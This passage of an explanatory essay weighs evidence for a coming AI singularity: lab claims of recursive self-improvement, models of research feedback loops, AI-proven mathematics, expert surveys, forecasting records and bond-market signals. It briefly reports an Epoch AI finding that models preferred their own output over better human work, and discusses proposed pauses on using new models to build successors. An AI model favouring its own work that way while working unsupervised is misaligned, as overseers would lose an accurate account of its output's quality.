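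Six weeks later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems were helping researchers design, train and debug the next generation of systems. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

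The two statements may describe different periods, because three of the four models came out after Argon. They are also about different things, since a company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. An executive praising his products in an interview also has less reason to be careful than staff writing a safety report.

But both statements could be true even of the same months. If AI supplied the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find, it could be a major factor in Google's progress without making the line on the chart any steeper, so a steady rate doesn't show that AI contributes little. An intelligence explosion would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the work, and the steady rate does show that this had not yet happened.

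The difference between the companies is a reason not to read too much into METR's result. Google had capable AI systems, enormous computing power and strong reasons to use both. If AI systems of late 2026 reliably doubled the pace of research, Google should have noticed some acceleration too. Perhaps Anthropic learned to use its models sooner. If so, Google should show a clear acceleration within months, and its next safety report will be better evidence than another survey of programmers.

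### Nine percent, against the 15 percent required

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that progress can keep accelerating without more computing power or people. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to sustaining such acceleration.

Like r, the returns to research effort, their condition weighs the help that better AI gives to research against ideas getting harder to find. It also treats AI software and AI capability as separate things. Progress accelerates by itself if

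(effect of existing software on new discoveries) + (effect of software on capability) × (effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The effect of existing technology on new discoveries is below 1 in older industries and, by existing estimates, in software too, so the loop through capability has to make up the difference.

They measured capability with the Epoch index and found that the condition holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point had added about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, research productivity doubles every eight points, but the condition requires it to double every five. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though they saw ample evidence that the gain from each point was rising.

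Both percentages could easily be wrong. The 9 percent relies on engineers' own reports. Suppose, for illustration, that they reported becoming four times as productive over some stretch of progress. If they had in fact become 9.5 times as productive, the return would have been 15 percent. Although 9.5 is more than twice the reported gain, Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in November was about 10.

The estimate is just as likely to be too high, because it treats engineers' productivity as research productivity. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making researchers 9 percent more productive makes research only 4.4 percent more productive. The true return would then have been less than a third of what the loop needs.

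The 15 percent figure is also uncertain. It depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how many points a given improvement in software adds to the index, and nobody outside the companies has good data on either. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration tentative and point out that a loop can be strong enough at one moment and too weak later, so progress might speed up for a year and then slow down.

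They also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become much better at optimisation that AI companies can score automatically, but improve more slowly at other valuable work. The index could then rise quickly with little effect on the rest of the economy. METR's finding has the same limit, since it covers well-specified tasks.

METR's assessment is compatible with the calibration, although it would probably raise the 9 percent figure. Anthropic doubled its pace while its supply of computing was growing, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue after that supply stops growing. The two pieces of work are not fully independent, because the calibration's lead author, Cunningham, works at METR. He and his coauthors ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. That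 share would be the most direct measure of the handover, but no company publishes it.

### Who has the ideas

There is now good evidence outside AI research that machines can have important ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

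One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximate computation. This work went well beyond helping people test their own ideas. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

But people chose the problems, and a proof is unusually easy to check. A single prompt to try 4,000 problems works well when the failures are easy to discard. In most research, a bad idea is hard to tell from a good one until somebody has spent months and a lot of money on it.

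Epoch AI tested models on less tidy tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the models against that standard, the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

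An average of 82 percent is high, and a person could probably turn such drafts into finished work quickly. But a system that can't tell its own work from better work is poorly suited to working unsupervised. If it also trains its successor, the successor may have the same weakness.

Choosing what to work on seems even harder for AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

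With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. The gap between it and people is too large for the margin of error to explain. The test is flawed, though, because it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, and a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety.

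These results are consistent with AI now being strong at finding solutions but unreliable at judging which problems and solutions matter. Forecasters who expect full automation of AI research in 2027 assume that this judgement will improve as quickly as coding did. The fall in TASTE scores between generations is weak evidence against this. But AI research gives models more to learn from than most fields do, because it is possible to test whether a change to a training method improves the resulting model.

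For Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain who use AI, and reported the results in *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that makes a scientist about 1.2 times as productive, well below the tenfold gain Cotra infers for Anthropic's researchers. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk.

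If scientists typically have a growing backlog of ideas to test, machines could become the main source of hypotheses while science sped up only a little, because laboratories would still test them at much the same pace. That would count as a handover in the pre-singularity picture, though hardly anyone outside science would notice it.

### The eve of the singularity

In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In July he had said that we were already in it. Nothing suggests that AI became less capable between the two remarks, so they show how loosely even the head of an AI company uses the word. He gave no date and said that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

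Altman also said that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better, because AI would make things cheap. If he is right, someone waiting for explosive growth in the official statistics could miss the singularity he describes.

Altman was not very confident that a company could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong, and he wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". A week earlier, according to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which it could not use the model to develop the next one.

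The faster progress became, the more a rule like that would slow it. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times, and the ninth doubling takes 16 days. If each doubling needed a new model and research stopped during every cooling-off period, the nine periods would add 18 to 27 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and some improvements would not need a new one. But a mandatory wait also adds a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. If it applied to every improvement, the proof by Li and colleagues implies that the equation would no longer reach infinity on any date.

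Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. By December 2026, two of the people best able to slow it had proposed that governments make them do so, though their companies were still using AI to build better AI. Their proposals are a good reason to add some time to any forecast that ignores politics. How much to add depends on whether a limit would bind every company, including those in China, and whether inspectors could tell what a company was using its newest model for.

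## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets say

Altman and Amodei run companies that gain when investors believe a singularity is close, and few outsiders can inspect the evidence behind their forecasts. For a less self-interested opinion, one can ask many informed people for a date or look at what investors do with their money.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone chose to use them. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Other respondents got nearly the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

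A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. Grace and colleagues said they did not know why the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. The most likely reason is that the job question followed questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and people who picture whole jobs soon think of one that seems very hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract and brings fewer such cases to mind. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although they were asked not to.

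A year earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164. A year of news therefore brought the first date forward by 13 years and the second by 48, which suggests that few respondents had worked out an answer beforehand.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years.

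### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show how their views change. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, which was mainly about geopolitics.

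In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI system would beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The superforecasters' median was 2047.

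Both dates assume that such a system arrives this century, which the median member of each group gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the dates are later. An expert who held all the median views would see a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

The question also asked panellists to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and experts might not agree until years after it appears. The Forecasting Research Institute previously revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after critics objected to how it had presented another question that asked people to predict other people's judgement.

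A bigger reason for doubt is that the panel's short-term and long-term answers are hard to reconcile. METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's slower measured trend. But they did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. That would require the doubling time to lengthen to about three years as soon as 2026 ended.

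The two medians may reflect different people's forecasts, and some respondents may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks. Still, such an abrupt slowdown is hard to explain. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, nearly the experts' forecast for December. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which is more plausible but still slow.

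Panellists had become more impressed by AI since the previous summer. The institute asked them to rate its likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 and a 35 percent chance to levels 9 and 10 combined. Many of them therefore think AI could matter as much as farming did before it can outdo the best professionals in every office job. If they are right, an economic singularity might come before 2050, even if the technology develops as the panel expects.

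### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5 percent of American workers think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

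*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In a repeat survey a month later, the public figure had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

Anthropic's economists then fed each person's answers into the model behind their scenarios for transformative AI, to calculate how fast the economy would be growing in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff. The staff's figure is higher than the 15 percent in the most extreme scenario.

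A model calculated these growth rates from survey answers; nobody in either group forecast them. The public's 5.4 percent is well over twice the usual US rate, yet on average the public thought AI could do 28 percent of their working hours by 2030. Because the model turns such moderate answers into a historic boom, it probably exaggerates the growth implied by the staff's answers too. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute more than any other factor to the gap between the public's 5.4 percent and the staff's 17.1 percent. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public say it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters. METR had found such reports unreliable, even from technical workers.

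The most useful finding is that, in both groups, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the staff share the other group's view of how automation affects employment. The staff do expect AI to improve sooner, perhaps because they have seen its progress first-hand.

### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

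Critics sometimes explain early dates as wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She noticed that they tended to expect this around the time they would turn 70, when they could still benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people put favourable predictions at the latest date within their lifetimes.

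Kelly's evidence was a handful of anecdotes. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea by comparing 95 dated predictions about AI, from a database of 257, with the predictors' life expectancies. Many dates fell well before the predictor's expected death and many well after, with no sign of the pattern Maes had noticed. The best-known singularity forecasters don't fit it either. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and Solomonoff, who was born in 1926, would have been about 110 when his equation reached infinity.

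Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern that is harder to dismiss. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed. Predicting AI in about 20 years is convenient because the date is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

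The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047, and the expert panel in 2026 gave 2050, so both put the event 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, because the groups and definitions differ. But three years of very fast progress should have brought the event closer, and the medians do not reflect that. The forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027 do not follow this pattern, and people will be able to check them soon.

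### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. A forecaster who allowed six to eighteen months for whatever those leaders promised within six would have done well.

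| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon (most panellists) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
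| Work tasks done with AI's help (most panellists) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most panellists about both tests, so their errors were larger than his. He attributes his own errors mainly to doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

That explanation also limits what the scores can show, because if one change of trend caused most of the errors, the table counts a single mistake several times. Not all forecasters made that mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey and found that its median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7. Their only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62 percent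 and AI scored 82.

Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* shows individuals mostly moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone in it who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did. These people read the same news and each other's posts, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations would be.

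In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. AI nearly reached that score 13 months later, in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. A tempting way to correct the panel's 2050 date for such underestimates of AI progress is to shrink the remaining 24 years by the same factor, which gives 2031.

But most of the same forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, so correcting for their record on the economy would not change the date. A good record of forecasting benchmarks shows that someone understands how quickly laboratories improve at things they can measure. An economic singularity also depends on weak links, robots and how fast businesses change, and nobody has a record of forecasting those because no forecast of explosive growth has yet come due. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*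 (2025), which describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, similarly notes that even with measurements of how well AI does AI research, people disagree over whether automating that research would transform the economy.

The record is therefore a good reason to forecast earlier dates for research automation, but a much weaker reason to do so for explosive growth.

### What interest rates should show

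Some economists trust market prices more than surveys because investors lose money when they are wrong. If many people expected explosive growth or catastrophe, long-term interest rates should rise. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less reason. Borrowers would have to offer both groups a higher return to persuade them to lend.

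Hanson's old assumption about what investors demand, with the danger of catastrophe added, makes a rough formula:

interest rate after inflation = 3% + growth in consumption per person + yearly chance of catastrophe

With ordinary growth of 2 percent and no danger of catastrophe, the interest rate is 5 percent. If investors are certain that growth will stay at 2 percent for ten years and then run at 20 percent for the next twenty, growth averages 14 percent and a 30-year bond has to yield 17 percent. If they think this faster growth is possible but not certain, they average the bond's value to them over that future and one of ordinary growth. The table gives the results, using continuous compounding, for this case and for a possible catastrophe that makes the bond worthless.

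| Chance investors give it | Rate, if they expect explosive growth | Rate, if they expect catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% | nobody buys the bond |

The two columns are almost the same, so it is hard to tell from interest rates whether investors hope for a singularity or fear one. The effect is also small unless the belief is strong. Investors who give explosive growth a 20 percent chance ask for only 0.7 points more, because they still value the bond mainly for the futures in which growth stays ordinary. Rates often move that much for reasons unrelated to AI. Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a singularity within 20 years, but they can't show that investors consider one unlikely.

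Comparing interest rates just before and after AI news should remove some of the noise. In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this for major models released by leading laboratories in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US government bond yields fell. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) puts the total effect at 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25 percent.

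Under the simple formula, a fall means that the releases made investors less hopeful about growth or less afraid of catastrophe. The implied change in their expectations is hard to believe. In the example above, a fall of 1.5 points would require investors to have given explosive growth a 37 percent chance at the start of 2023 and ruled it out by the end of 2024, while AI was improving quickly.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* repeats the test with a wider set of models, including ones that anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the median release of a downloadable model. With both kinds included, the total effect is much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may think that freely available AI affects the economy differently. It seems at least as likely that the data cannot support a firm conclusion, because the number of releases was modest and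 inflation and government borrowing were also moving bond prices during the two years studied.

### When a singularity would lower interest rates

Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes investors share in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) drops that assumption. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household ends up a quarter poorer because most of the gains go to founders, early backers and companies that do not exist yet, in which it cannot buy a stake.

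Investors who fear a singularity can buy shares in listed AI companies, which do well if one happens. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent each year, they will pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI shares as from other shares. High prices for AI shares might therefore reflect a wish for insurance more than optimism about profits.

With the same numbers, the interest-rate test works in reverse. In Chen's model, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. Safe bonds would still pay after a singularity of this kind, so people would want more of them, and a 1 percent yearly chance of such a singularity would lower the interest rate by about two percentage points. Falling yields around AI releases might mean that investors had become more worried about a singularity, not less. We can't use interest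 rates to tell whether investors expect explosive growth without knowing who they think will get the proceeds.

Even investors who are sure of their view may not trade on it, so prices may not reflect it. Someone who expects interest rates to soar can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays only when other investors come to agree, and it may lose money every year until then. Nobody could collect the winnings after a catastrophe, and they would matter little in a world of enormous wealth. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because companies are now borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises rates whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

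### Inside and outside the laboratories

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out why experts who know the same facts don't move closer to agreement as evidence comes in. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

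Twenty of the researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most described the same progression, from assistants that speed up programming to systems that run whole research projects. Company researchers mostly saw a clear way to get there through small improvements, but academics more often saw major obstacles and questioned, for example, whether a machine could have the rare idea that changes a field.

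The interviews suggest several reasons besides evidence why people at the companies and academics hold different views. People at the companies discuss these scenarios regularly, and their leaders encourage it. One said that seeing objections fail every two years had persuaded him. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Researchers who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a company, and the companies have investors to impress.

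These causes push in opposite directions, so they do not show which side is right. Selection and incentives make the companies' confidence less informative, and academic caution is also less informative if people would be penalised for saying anything else. The sample provides weak support for generalising about either group, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. The split is also incomplete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

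Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. Answers included AI that works alone on 40-hour projects and AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. At the time, leading systems could handle software tasks of an hour or two. A year later, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and Cotra estimated a roughly tenfold productivity gain for Anthropic's researchers. Interviewing the same people again would show whether these developments had changed their minds. If the sceptics' dates have not moved, the disagreement was not mainly about those milestones.

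### A dispute about history

Fisher, a political theorist, and Severini would expect many of them not to have moved. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally about how technological change works, and that knowing more about AI cannot settle it. The paper traces the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating or each wave of it levels off.

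Kurzweil's answer to the last question is that a new technology always takes over when an old one reaches its limits. The failure of a particular technology therefore cannot refute him, because a successor may always be on its way. Fisher and Severini distinguish believers like Kurzweil, who consider the transformation inevitable, from those like Bostrom, who consider it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

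The American historian Henry Adams made a forecast half a century before von Foerster. He noticed that coal production kept doubling, proposed a general "Law of Acceleration", and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Adams knew nothing about computers, yet his date is within two years of von Foerster's and of several forecasts for automated AI research. Because he took one industrial statistic and applied it to everything, it is more likely that a date in the 2020s is easy to get from a curve that bends upwards than that he was remarkably perceptive.

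Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", hold one of the most developed sceptical views. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why a middle ground between their position and *AI 2027* is hard to find, and says that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. They also warned readers not to adopt their position merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 are no reason to abandon it.

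Fisher and Severini's account fits the arguments over Kurzweil's charts and ancient population figures very well. It fits the newer disputes about automated research less well, because laboratories could measure how quickly ideas get harder to find and how many AI agents can usefully work at once. Fisher and Severini's first question has also mattered much less since January 2025, because a machine that proves famous conjectures has most of the intelligence that forecasts are about, whatever philosophers call it. Estimates of how quickly the rest of the economy would follow still depend largely on which historical comparison one trusts.

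They add that believing transformative AI is inevitable can help bring it about. A government or company convinced that somebody will soon build it has a strong reason to build it first, and its spending brings the date closer. Von Foerster hoped his forecast would frighten people into preventing the outcome it described. Forecasts of a singularity can do that too, but they also attract investors.
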